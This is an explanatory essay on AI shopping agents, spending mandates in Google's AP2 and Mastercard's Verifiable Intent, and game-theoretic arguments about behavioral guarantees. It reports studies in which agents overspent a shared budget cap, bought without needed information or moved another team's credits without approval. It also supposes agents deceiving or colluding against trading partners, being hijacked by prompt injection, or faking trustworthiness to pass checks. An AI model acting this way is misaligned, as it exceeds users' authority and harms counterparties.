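# Will trading partners require AI agents to carry limits? Spending mandates, scoped authority and behavioral guarantees in agent commerce

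## Agents that buy, and what their trading partners can ask of them

Agentic commerce is trade in which an AI system acts for a person or a firm. In *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Munday describes systems that find products, negotiate purchases and make payments for their users. These systems, called AI agents, are usually language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a payment service. The user states a goal in ordinary words and the agent works out the steps.

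AI agents still buy very little. The payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. Stripe had processed $40 billion in payments of every kind over the same weekend a year earlier. Agent orders are growing fast from this low base. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a live count by the fraud-prevention company Forter across its own network of merchants, shows 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season.

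AI agents are not very good at shopping yet. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa sent 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and that only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Just 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions. Companies are building payment systems for agents anyway. In November, OpenAI unveiled a Wallet that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent complete a payment within limits the customer sets.

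Every such purchase has a counterparty, meaning the other side of the deal or anyone else who must consent to it. This can be a shop, a marketplace, a card network, a bank or sometimes another agent. Any of them could refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't prove certain things about itself. The requirements people already meet when they pay are the easiest guide to what those things might be.

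### What a card payment expects of a person

Suppose a shopper buys running shoes for $90 from an online store, which the card industry calls the merchant. The store's payment processor sends card requests on behalf of the store's bank, the acquirer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the acquirer to the issuer, the bank that gave the shopper her card.

A shopper enters her card details and clicks "buy" on a $90 order. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), which draws on a briefing that Mastercard gave to Federal Reserve analysts, describes what happens next. The request travels from the store through the processor and the card network to the issuer. Automated tests check that the card is valid, that the account is open and in good standing, and that it has $90 of buying power. Fraud controls run at several points along the way. This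 step, called authorization, returns an answer within seconds, before any money moves.

Later, typically at least once a day, the store sends in its approved sales in a batch. During clearing, the network sorts them and tells each issuer what its cardholders bought, and during settlement it then works out the net sum each bank owes or receives. The U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works*, which explains how federal agencies take cards, describes the same two stages, authorization first and then clearing and settlement. If the shoes never arrive and the store will not help, the shopper can ask her issuer to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback.

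Software handles nearly all of an online purchase. The buyer contributes only at the start, mostly with one click. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025), a proposal for agent payments over a blockchain, notes that someone who clicks "buy" on a trusted page supplies authentication and intent at once. If she is buying shoes, nobody has to record separately that she wanted that pair at that price, because she was looking at them when she clicked.

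Stores and banks try to check that the person clicking is the cardholder. A website cannot take a signature, so stores often ask for the three-digit code on the back of the card, which shows little more than that the buyer has seen the card. British and European rules require strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs drawn from something the payer knows, has or is. The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that the traditional form of this check assumes a human who enters a PIN, gives a biometric or responds to a prompt on a phone. The approval must also cover specific transaction details, such as the amount and the payee, a requirement known as dynamic linking.

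Two further assumptions are harder to see from the checkout page. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out that traditional fraud models rely on patterns of human behavior. They add that most payment law requires a payment order to trace back to an authorized instruction from the account holder or the holder's legally recognized agent. Once the issuer has approved the charge, though, clearing and settlement work the same way whether a person or an AI agent made the purchase.

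### The same purchase with an agent

Now suppose the shopper tells an agent to buy shoes like her last pair when the price falls below $100. A store cuts its price while she is asleep, and the agent checks out. Payment specialists call a purchase "human not present" when the agent completes it alone, under limits the user approved earlier. EMVCo (2026), the technical body that manages the shared specifications for card payments, released a draft framework for such purchases on September 1.

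The issuer's ordinary tests may all pass because the card is valid and the account has the money, but the link between the shopper's wishes and this particular purchase is missing. She asked for shoes under $100, and the agent inferred the model, the size, the store and when to buy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, contrasts button clicks and forms, which leave a clear record of what the user agreed to, with the loose text, forwarded emails and voice notes that an agent has to interpret. Davidovic and Tourpe call the change a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay".

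Agents also make authentication less reliable. An agent can't supply a fingerprint, but if the shopper gives it her password and card code, it can pass some checks as her. Passing those checks is then weaker evidence that the shopper herself is buying. The documentation of AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, lists as open questions whether the user authorized the purchase, whether the request reflects what she wanted or an error by the model, and who is accountable if it goes wrong.

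An agent can avoid all of this by looking like a human customer. Some agents fill in web forms in a browser as a person would, and South judges it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. Most agent orders are probably still placed this way. In the week of November 23, 2026, only 20% of the agent orders that Forter counted went through a commerce protocol, a set of standard message formats that shops and agents use to deal with each other. The other 80% presumably went through checkout pages made for people.

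South prefers delegation. The agent presents an access token, a piece of data that gives access to a service, and the token identifies both the user who granted the authority and the agent acting on it. The store then knows that it is dealing with software, and on whose behalf.

### Identity, authority and behavior

Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, observes that logins and authentication prompts all check whether you are who you say you are. When an agent is making the purchase, a trading partner has more to ask than that.

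A store can ask which agent it is dealing with, which company runs it, and which user it serves, so that it knows whom to block or pursue after a bad order. EMVCo says it may develop "Know Your Agent" capabilities, similar to banks' identity checks on customers, along with a marker for transactions made by agents. But even a correctly identified agent may be buying something its user never approved.

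That is a matter of authority, or what the agent may do. Useful authority is scoped, meaning the user limits it by amount, payee, item, time or number of uses. An agent proves its authority mainly with a mandate, a signed digital record of what the user has authorized.

Proof of identity and proof of authority both rest on three pieces of cryptography:

- A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from any piece of data. Change one character of the shopper's order and the fingerprint comes out completely different, and finding a second order with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. A store and a bank can therefore confirm that they mean the same order by comparing hashes.
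- A **digital signature** depends on a pair of linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer's software combines the private key with the hash of a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A thief with the key signs just as validly as its owner, and a valid signature is no evidence that the signer read or understood the text.
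- A **verifiable credential** is a set of claims that an issuer has signed, such as a bank's statement that the holder of a certain key may charge a certain account. (The issuer of a credential need not be the issuer of a card.) AP2's *Glossary* describes the usual arrangement: an issuer signs, a holder presents, and a verifier checks. The holder also proves control of the key, so that a copied credential is useless by itself, and may reveal only some of the claims.

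These tools establish who signed what, but not how the agent will use its permission. A counterparty that cares about this needs a behavioral guarantee, which is evidence or a promise about the agent's conduct, such as a certificate, a track record, insurance, or an attestation (a signed statement about which software or model is running). *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that authorization must extend beyond identity and credentials to continuous assessment of behavior. South lists automated verification that an agent keeps to its goals and constraints as an unsolved problem.

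An agent can have valid authority to pay and still use it with poor judgment. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested sixteen models on shopping errands, taking the technical right to pay as given and changing one circumstance at a time: the return policy, the price, the urgency, or the product information on the point the shopper cared about. Fifteen people playing the shopper marked how far they would let an agent go without asking. The models went further, committing to purchases even when they had assessed the crucial information as missing.

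The prompt favored buying, since it said that the user did not want unnecessary interruptions and that a recommendation alone left the job unfinished. Real users give instructions like that, so the setup is not far-fetched. However, the fifteen models were judging from someone else's profile, and no real money was at stake.

A second experiment makes authority harder to separate from behavior. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of AI agents working together inside a company, agents dealing with a simulated customer could each approve payments of up to $20, under a total cap of $40 for the quarter. Payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those the overspend came from several agents' payments, each permitted on its own. In about two-thirds of the 48, the agent that exceeded the cap could see the running total, but only one acknowledged the cap.

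One could equally call this bad behavior or a badly enforced limit, because a program that added up the payments would have stopped it. EMVCo's draft includes roughly that kind of remedy, a shared record that several parties can consult when a user sets a cumulative budget. If a user can state a rule in advance and software can check it, the rule can be enforced by limiting the agent's authority instead of relying on its behavior. That is much harder to do with an instruction like "Don't buy if the reviews leave you unsure about the fit."

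### Limits around an agent and limits within it

A *bounded agent* is an agent with limits on its possible actions. The limits may be external, set by what others will accept from it, or internal, set by its own disposition. A *flexible maximizer* picks whatever available action best serves its goal and treats a rule only as an obstacle or a possible penalty. A flexible maximizer whose payment card declines every charge above $100 is also a bounded agent, because the card limits it from outside. But it lacks a *constraint-following disposition*, a settled tendency to keep to a rule even when breaking it would serve the goal better.

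*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a task in which an agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its team's budget runs short. The official route is to scale the services, request an extension and record the decision. The agent can also take a shortcut by moving credits from another team without the finance approval that the policy requires.

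If the finance system rejects every unapproved transfer, the credits stay put whatever the agent is like, and someone who sees only the accounts learns nothing about its character. If the system would allow the transfer and only a written policy forbids it, the two kinds of agent can behave differently, but only if following the rule hinders the agent's goal. As long as the extension request works, a flexible maximizer has little reason to take from another team's budget.

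The experiment was of the second kind, and the models were technically able to take the shortcut. Ten models were tested on seven tasks of this design under eight sets of conditions, and they took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

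Each set of conditions had 210 runs, so even if all 86 cases had fallen among the blocked runs, the agent would still have left the shortcut alone in most of them. That is encouraging, but it does not show that the agent is disposed to avoid shortcuts, since it may never have noticed the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that their label describes an action and does not identify its cause.

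Unlike these researchers, a shop or a bank cannot rerun a purchase with the limit removed. It sees only payments that stay inside the limit. A requirement to carry limits could therefore spread through all of agent commerce without making agents that are disposed to follow constraints any more common there.

### Four views of what comes next

One view is that proof of authority will become a condition of payment, because shops, networks and banks will not accept charges that they cannot trace to a user's permission. A stronger version is that trading partners will also want guarantees of behavior, since permission to spend does not settle how an agent will use it. Skeptics expect agents to trade without either requirement, because sellers want the sale and existing card systems, fraud checks and refunds can handle the mistakes. A fourth view is that flexible maximizers will meet whatever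 requirements appear and still win, by getting more than their rivals out of every choice the rules leave open.

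## The case that proof of authority will become a condition of payment

Google and Mastercard argue that an agent should have to prove what its user authorized before it can pay, and each company has published a specification for that proof. One principle of Google's specification, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action." According to AP2's documentation, a language model's output is ambiguous and partly random, so trust in a payment requires a record of what the user agreed to, not only an interpretation of that output.

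Suppose an agent orders sneakers for $199. If the shopper signed a statement beforehand allowing those sneakers at up to $200, a bank can compare the order with the statement without having to work out what the model was doing.

Mastercard's chief digital officer makes the same argument from the card network's side. Fourez (2026) writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that as agents gain autonomy, trust "must be proven."

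Each party to a payment would want proof of the agent's authority for its own protection, even if no law required it. Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), lists the risks of going without it. A store faces more chargebacks and has no evidence that the agent was authorized. The card network has to handle disputes in which nobody can say who approved the payment. The company that runs the agent may be liable for purchases that it cannot trace to anyone's permission. AP2's documentation adds that banks may hesitate to approve agents' payments and that users may be reluctant to trust agents with their money.

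This case holds even if agents can't be trusted. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads, such as a product description, as instructions. It therefore counts every model and agent as a potential attacker. The implementation notes in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* say the aim is to constrain agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy." A store can check a signature and compare two prices even if it can't tell whether an agent has been hijacked.

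AP2 therefore bounds agents entirely from outside. A flexible maximizer with a valid mandate passes every check that a rule-abiding agent would pass.

Mastercard's announcement quotes eight supporters, all technology or payment companies: Google, Adyen, Basis Theory, Checkout.com, Getnet, Fiserv, IBM and Worldpay. Fiserv's representative expects less fraud and better results in disputes. But several of the eight will sell the new checks to merchants. None is a retailer or card-issuing bank, and those are the parties that usually pay for a chargeback.

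### Five roles and two mandates

Version 0.2 of AP2 added support for purchases made while the user is absent. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited tickets the moment they go on sale. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the donation to April 28, 2026. FIDO's working groups now develop both Google's and Mastercard's specifications.

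AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. It can be a wallet app, a browser or an ordinary part of the agent's own app, but it must not contain a language model.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details. It releases a payment token, a stand-in for the card number that is good only for a particular purchase.
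- The **merchant** sets the price, signs the cart and fulfills the order.
- The **merchant payment processor** charges the payment on the merchant's behalf.

Merchants, processors and credential providers may also use language models, but not to check mandates. Those checks must run in deterministic code, conventional software that always produces the same output for the same input. One company may play several or all of the roles.

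AP2 splits the agent's permission into two mandates. A *checkout mandate* covers what the agent buys, and the store checks it. A *payment mandate* covers how the agent pays, and the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network check it.

If the user is present, she reviews the finished cart and approves both mandates in closed form, for exactly that purchase. If she will be away, she approves open mandates, which state her limits. The agent later signs closed mandates itself and presents them with the open ones. The verifier then checks whether the purchase is within her limits.

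An open mandate specifies the agent's public key, so a copy is useless to anyone who lacks the matching private key. AP2 suggests keeping the signing step away from the language model. The model would request a signature from deterministic code, which would check the closed mandate before signing it.

Verifiers also need a reason to believe that the user approved the open mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two arrangements. In one, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the user a credential, which her wallet uses to sign. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows her the terms and signs on her behalf. The second is simpler because she needs no credential in advance, but every verifier has to decide whether to trust that company.

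### A $199 purchase under a $200 mandate

AP2 gives the example of buying a pair of gold sneakers. The open checkout mandate in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* allows one pair of a particular model, in women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant. The open payment mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets a maximum of 20,000 cents and names Demo Merchant as the only payee. Both mandates expire one hour after they are created.

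AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the order of events. Applied to the sneakers, it runs like this:

1. The trusted surface shows the shopper both open mandates. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them. The payment mandate contains a hash of the checkout mandate, so nobody can pair it with a different one.
2. The shopper leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout for one pair at $199, with standard shipping and 30-day returns.
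3. The agent computes a hash of the signed checkout and puts it into a closed payment mandate for 19,900 cents. It signs this 13 seconds after the open mandates were created and sends it, along with the open one, to the credential provider. The provider checks the two against each other and returns a payment token.
4. Six seconds later, the agent signs a closed checkout mandate that contains the same hash. It sends the shop this mandate, the open one and the token.
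5. The shop checks the mandates and asks its processor to charge the payment. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt, which contains a hash of the closed mandate it answers.

Both closed mandates contain the same checkout hash. If the shop raised its price to $205 after the agent had signed, the new checkout would have a different hash and neither mandate would match it. The hash also lets the credential provider tie its payment to one cart without seeing its contents.

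Each verifier must refuse to proceed if its own check fails. The credential provider, and the network if it takes part, must withhold the token unless the payment mandate is genuine and the payment meets all the mandate's limits. The shop must not complete an order without a valid checkout mandate that matches its latest signed checkout. The processor must refuse a token meant for a different checkout. Any of them may hire another company to do the checking.

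Here is how three changes to the sneaker purchase would fail:

| Attempted purchase | Check that fails | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $199 at Demo Merchant, within the hour | None | Nobody |
| $201 at Demo Merchant, within the hour | Amount range: 20,100 cents exceeds 20,000 | The credential provider |
| $199 at another shop, within the hour | Allowed payees on the payment mandate, allowed merchants on the checkout mandate | The credential provider and the other shop |
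| $199 at Demo Merchant, after 61 minutes | Expiry of both open mandates | The credential provider and Demo Merchant |

At $201, Demo Merchant's own check would pass because the example's checkout mandate limits the item and the shop but not the price. The sale would stop only because the shop receives no token. The agent might write $199 in the payment mandate for a $201 cart. The credential provider sees only the cart's hash, so it could approve that amount, but the shop would then have a token for $2 less than the cart total.

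A sale can still go through after a refusal. The shop or the credential provider can return an error that brings the shopper back to approve the purchase herself, and she might well pay the extra dollar.

The example is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, both open mandates are signed with a key labeled as the agent provider's, so a bank that verifies the signature learns only that the provider vouches for the shopper's consent and gets no proof from the shopper. Second, AP2 forbids the agent to sign another closed mandate under the same open one until it has a receipt showing that the previous closed mandate was rejected. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject duplicates, but the specification does not require them to. If none of them did, a dishonest agent could spend $199 twice under a $200 cap.

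The mandates and receipts also serve as evidence if the shopper disputes the charge. Anyone who has all of them can recompute the hashes and confirm which cart the shop signed, which limits the shopper approved and which payment the processor accepted. AP2 leaves card networks and others to decide who bears the loss.

### What a user can limit

The sneaker mandate uses only a few of the available limits. AP2 defines eight constraints for payment mandates:

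| Constraint | What the user sets | When the verifier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | A currency, a maximum and, if wanted, a minimum | The amount is outside the range or in another currency |
| Budget | A total for repeated payments | This payment and the earlier ones add up to more than the total |
| Recurrence | A frequency from daily to annually, or on demand, and optionally a number of uses | The payment comes too soon, or no uses remain |
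| Allowed payees | A list of merchants | The payee is not on the list |
| Allowed payment instruments | A list of cards or accounts | The agent wants to use a different one |
| Allowed initiation providers | A list of firms that may start a payment for the user | A different firm starts it |
| Execution date | An earliest date, a latest date or both | The payment date is outside the window |
| Reference | The hash of the open checkout mandate | The purchase belongs to a different checkout mandate |

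Most of these need only the mandates themselves. The budget needs a memory as well. If the user sets a total of *B* and the agent has already made payments *a*₁ to *a*ₙ₋₁, the next payment *a*ₙ passes only if

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ ≤ *B*.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a $300 monthly limit on groceries, which a fourth purchase could exceed even though the card is valid and the store has done nothing wrong. Enforcing the limit therefore requires a running total. If the agent can pay from two wallets and each counts only its own payments, both may approve purchases that together exceed the limit. EMVCo's proposed shared record would address this.

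Checkout mandates have two constraints of their own, a list of allowed merchants and a list of items. The item check is strict in both directions. In AP2's illustration, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. Either pair of shoes passes if the cart also contains the socks. Red shoes alone fail, and so do red and blue shoes together. AP2 suggests treating this as a network flow problem, in which each entry on the user's list sends its quantity to acceptable items in the cart. The cart passes only if

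maximum flow = total quantity requested = total quantity in the cart.

If the flow equals the quantity requested, the user gets everything she asked for. If it also equals the quantity in the cart, the agent has added nothing extra.

The item constraint matches products by ID, typically a stock number. A user who wants "shoes like my last pair" therefore needs a list of specific products before she signs, or she has to drop the constraint and let the agent choose.

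AP2 requires an open mandate to name the agent's key and an open payment mandate to refer to its checkout mandate, but it does not require the user to set a spending cap, a payee or an expiry time. A trading partner could therefore insist on a mandate from every agent and still receive some that limit almost nothing. Proof of authority meaningfully limits an agent only if users choose to set limits or verifiers reject mandates that are too broad.

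Anyone may also define a new constraint, such as a rule that the shop must accept returns, by specifying its format and how to evaluate it. But a verifier must treat any constraint it does not recognize as failed. This keeps shops from ignoring inconvenient limits. It also means that purchases with unusual limits will be refused until enough shops and wallets support those limits, so for now most users will probably stay with prices, payees and dates.

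Version 0.2 still has flaws. The maximum in an amount range should be a whole number of cents, but the short example for that field gives 100.50. A developer who followed the example and entered a $200 cap as 200.00 could end up with a $2 cap, which would be safe because the agent could buy hardly anything. An error in the other direction could be unsafe because it would set the cap a hundred times too high.

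### Mastercard's chain of credentials

Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, co-developed with Google, in March 2026. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that coordinates permission and Verifiable Intent as the layer that supplies evidence of it. The two overlap a good deal. Both use the same format for signed credentials, tie the payment to the cart with a shared hash, and let an agent buy on its own within limits. Borthwick's draft proposal for further constraints divides Verifiable Intent's limits into what an agent may purchase and how it may settle, as AP2 does.

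Verifiable Intent differs mainly in how it connects a purchase to a person. It uses up to three layers of credentials, and each layer names the key that has to sign the next one:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card, the card scheme and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
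| 2, user present | The user's device | The final cart and payment details | About 15 minutes |
| 2, user absent | The user's device | Limits on the cart and the payment, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent | The agent | The final payment details for the network and the final cart for the merchant, as separate credentials | About 5 minutes |

A purchase that the user confirms herself, such as "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99," needs only the first two layers, because the agent only passes the details along. A request such as "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse" needs all three, because the agent picks the products after the user has signed.

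To check the racket purchase, the network starts with the credential provider's signature on layer 1, which identifies the cardholder's device. The device's signature on layer 2 shows that the cardholder set the $300 limit and approved this agent's key. The agent's signature on layer 3 shows which payment it made. Because the chain starts with a company that already handles the user's card, and the user's own device signs the limits, it is better evidence of consent than the signature in AP2's sneaker example, where the agent's provider signs for the shopper. AP2 also allows the stronger arrangement.

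A 30-day lifetime gives an agent the weeks it may need to watch prices, but a thief who stole the agent's key on the second day could use it within the user's limits for the other 28 days, unless someone noticed. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. An hour is enough to buy sneakers already in stock, but not if the agent is waiting for sneakers that may go on sale next week. Layer 3 can expire much sooner because it covers a single purchase that the agent is already completing.

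Both specifications use selective disclosure to restrict what each party sees. The signed mandate contains hashes of some details instead of the details, and the agent reveals only the details that a verifier needs. If a user allowed five shops, the shop that makes the sale can confirm it is on the list without learning who the other four are. Each hash also includes a random value, so a shop can't identify the others by hashing its competitors' names.

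In Verifiable Intent, the network receives the final payment details and the merchant receives the final cart. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* reports that no single participant sees the full record. AP2 splits the information similarly between its two mandates, but the payment token, which can contain the payment mandate, passes through the merchant on its way to the processor. The way the wallet builds the token may therefore determine whether the merchant can read the user's price cap.

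By Mastercard's own account, software can check the amount, payee and merchant when the agent buys, but the product's name, brand, color and size are included only for information. Unless the user listed particular items, the chain can prove that the agent spent less than $300 at Tennis Warehouse, but not that it chose a suitable racket. The specification is still a draft (version 0.1) and doesn't cover dispute resolution or compliance with payment law.

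### A "must" for those who opted in

AP2 has no formats for browsing a catalog or updating a cart, so it needs a commerce protocol around it. It is designed to work with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the wider purchase and lets people buy from merchants inside Google's AI Mode and Gemini. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, in the version of August 25, 2026, requires a shop in certain sessions to reject an agent's order that arrives without a mandate. This is the most explicit requirement in any of these documents.

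The requirement takes effect through a negotiation between the shop and the platform, the company that runs the agent. The shop publishes a profile on its website listing the features it supports, and the platform points the shop to a similar profile. The shop's software compares the two. If both include AP2 mandates, neither side may go back to an ordinary checkout during that session.

From then on, the shop has to sign every version of the checkout, and the platform has to verify the signature before showing the checkout to the user. When the platform submits the order, it must include a checkout mandate that contains the checkout as the shop signed it. The shop confirms that the signature is its own and that the items and totals are still current. If the mandate is missing, the shop must refuse the order with the error code `mandate_required`. Other codes cover a mandate that has expired,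 has an invalid signature or belongs to a different checkout.

A UCP checkout stays open for six hours by default, so the sneaker cart could easily outlast its one-hour mandate. Without the lock, the agent could then submit the same cart as an ordinary order, and the mandate would have protected nobody. The lock requires the agent to get a new mandate from the shopper instead.

These requirements apply only after both the shop and the platform have listed mandates in their profiles. If either leaves them out, the session never locks and the agent checks out in the ordinary way. A "must" in a technical standard binds only those who adopt the standard. UCP's general checkout format marks the AP2 field as optional, and AP2 has an error code, `mandates_not_supported`, for a verifier that does not accept mandates. The agent may respond to that code by using another kind of checkout.

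A platform that finds mandates burdensome can therefore stop listing them, and the lock on its earlier sessions would not apply to new ones. A shop could respond by refusing every platform that doesn't offer mandates, but the extension does not require this, and the shop would lose the sale. AP2's documentation does allow merchants to deal only with agents they trust. PayPal tells developers that trust in AP2 rests, for now, on signed mandates together with curated lists of approved participants. Under that arrangement, a merchant might still refuse an agent with a perfect mandate because the agent's provider is not on the list.

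UCP's rule does not apply to agents that fill in web pages like human customers, because they never negotiate. These agents probably still place most agent orders. Only a party they cannot avoid could impose a rule on them, and all those that pay by card need an issuer's approval. If issuers or card networks declined agents' payments that lacked a mandate, shops would have to ask for one whether or not they had adopted UCP. Issuers would first need a way to recognize that the buyer was an agent.

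## The case that trading partners will also demand guarantees of behavior

A mandate shows only that the user agreed to the payment. Even if every card issuer declined agents' charges without one, a seller still would not know how an agent treats the people it deals with.

An agent can harm a trading partner even when its payments stay within its spending mandate. For example, a café chain's agent might have a valid mandate to spend up to $5,000 with a coffee roaster. The roaster offers 10% off in return for a promise to reorder for three months, and shares a confidential price list. The agent could invent a lower quote from a rival, leak the price list, or take the discount and never reorder. It could also collude with other cafés' agents to hold prices down, or hidden text on a web page could hijack it.

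*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that counterparties may want assurances about an agent's behavior before they deal with it. If enough of them turned away agents without certain safeguards, developers would have a reason to add those safeguards. Web browsers already put similar pressure on websites by flagging those that don't use HTTPS encryption.

This is not very convincing for ordinary shopping. A shop that gets its $199 before shipping the sneakers has little reason to care about the buyer's character, apart from the risk of false returns and chargebacks. Some customers can also inspect what they receive. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who hires an agent to write software can test the code without knowing how reliable the agent is in general. The roaster takes a bigger risk because he gives a discount now in return for a promise he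 can't check.

### When keeping promises pays

The theory behind this view appears in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), in which the philosopher David Gauthier asked whether a person who cares only about her own goals has any reason to keep an agreement when she could gain by breaking it. He compared a *straightforward maximizer*, who does whatever serves her goals best and so cheats whenever she would gain by it, with a *constrained maximizer*. The constrained maximizer keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements even when she would gain more by cheating, provided she expects the other side to keep them too.

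In agent commerce, Gauthier's straightforward maximizer would be a flexible maximizer. His constrained maximizer has a conditional disposition to follow constraints, since she will still cheat people she recognizes as cheats.

Two strangers make a single deal, with no court to enforce it and no later business to protect. Each then keeps the agreement or breaks it, with these payoffs to the first party:

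| | The other keeps the agreement | The other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep it** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **You break it** | 1 | 1/3 |

Each party does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. But if both reason this way, each gets 1/3, half of what they would have had if both had kept it.

Constrained maximizers can escape this if they can recognize one another. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. In his model, whether constrained maximizers escape depends on their share of the population (*r*), the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate (*p*), and the chance that an unconstrained maximizer exploits a constrained one that has failed to recognize it (*q*).

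Everyone starts from the 1/3 that they get without cooperation. When two constrained agents recognize each other, each gains 1/3. When a maximizer exploits a constrained agent, the victim loses 1/3 and the maximizer gains 2/3. If agents meet at random, their expected payoffs are:

constrained: 1/3 + *r* × *p* × 1/3 − (1 − *r*) × *q* × 1/3

straightforward: 1/3 + *r* × *q* × 2/3

Subtract 1/3 from both and multiply by 3. The constrained agent does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to

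*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, *p*/*q* must exceed 3. With *p* at 60% and *q* at 20%, both kinds of agent expect exactly 0.40. If better screening cut *q* to 10%, the constrained agent would expect about 0.42 and the maximizer 0.37.

The condition is much harder to meet when constrained agents are rare:

| Share of constrained agents | *p*/*q* must exceed | Limit on *q* even if constrained agents always recognize each other |
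|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 9% |
| 25% | 5 | 20% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |

A new market for agents would therefore need its best screening at the start, when there is the least experience to base it on. The ratio also never falls below 2, so mildly informative evidence about an agent is not enough even when most agents are honest.

Gauthier wrote little about how people would exclude cheats. This gap is serious for public goods such as roads, which cheats can keep using, but smaller in trade because the roaster can decline the order.

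Treating a disposition as something one chooses also raises a problem. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. It does not show that two rational actors, each choosing a disposition with the other's choice in mind, would both choose constraint. The same problem could arise with AI agents. Although developers largely fix their agents' dispositions in training, so the agents don't choose again before each deal, the developers watch one another, and each might ask whether a slightly less scrupulous agent would win more business.

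### A signal that maximizers can't copy

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed how people might recognize one another's dispositions. People with a conscience feel guilt when they cheat, and such feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. Blushing, for example, is involuntary. Frank, Gilovich and Regan later had students talk for half an hour before playing a one-off game like Gauthier's, and the students predicted better than chance who would cheat.

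Frank also accounted for the cost of checking people. In his example, two cooperators earn 4 each, two cheats earn 2 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A cooperator can pay 1 to find out whom she is dealing with, which guarantees her 3. If she doesn't check, she earns on average 4 times the share of cooperators, which is more than 3 only when cooperators make up more than 75% of the population. Above that share, nobody checks and cheats prosper. Below it, cooperators check, so cheats can deal only with one another and earn 2. The population therefore settles at 75% cooperators.

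If agent markets work like this, demand for behavioral guarantees would limit itself. Trading partners would pay for them while bad agents were common, then stop paying as bad agents became rare.

The main objection is that untrustworthy people can benefit from imitating the signal. Parfit (2001) agrees that someone known to be trustworthy can enter agreements that would exclude a known cheat. But someone who only appeared trustworthy could enter the same agreements and then break them whenever that was to their advantage. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to keep this up, since their real intentions would sometimes show while they negotiated.

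That reply is weaker for AI agents. A language model doesn't blush, and it can easily generate an assurance that it will keep its word. A developer could train a maximizer to sound scrupulous. But people can examine software in ways they can't examine one another. Someone with enough access can read an agent's instructions, put a copy through thousands of trial deals, and then check that the agent in the market is the one that passed. These checks help only if the agent behaves in real deals as it did in the trials, which is far from certain.

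In practice a trading partner would see some kind of certificate, and a simple extension of Gauthier's model suggests how reliable it would have to be. Suppose that 90% of constrained agents and 30% of maximizers hold a certificate, and that constrained agents cooperate only when both sides hold one. Two constrained agents then cooperate in 81% of their meetings (0.9 × 0.9), while a maximizer exploits a constrained agent in 27% of theirs (0.3 × 0.9). The ratio of these two rates, *p*/*q*, is exactly 3, so constrained agents only break even when they make up half of the population.

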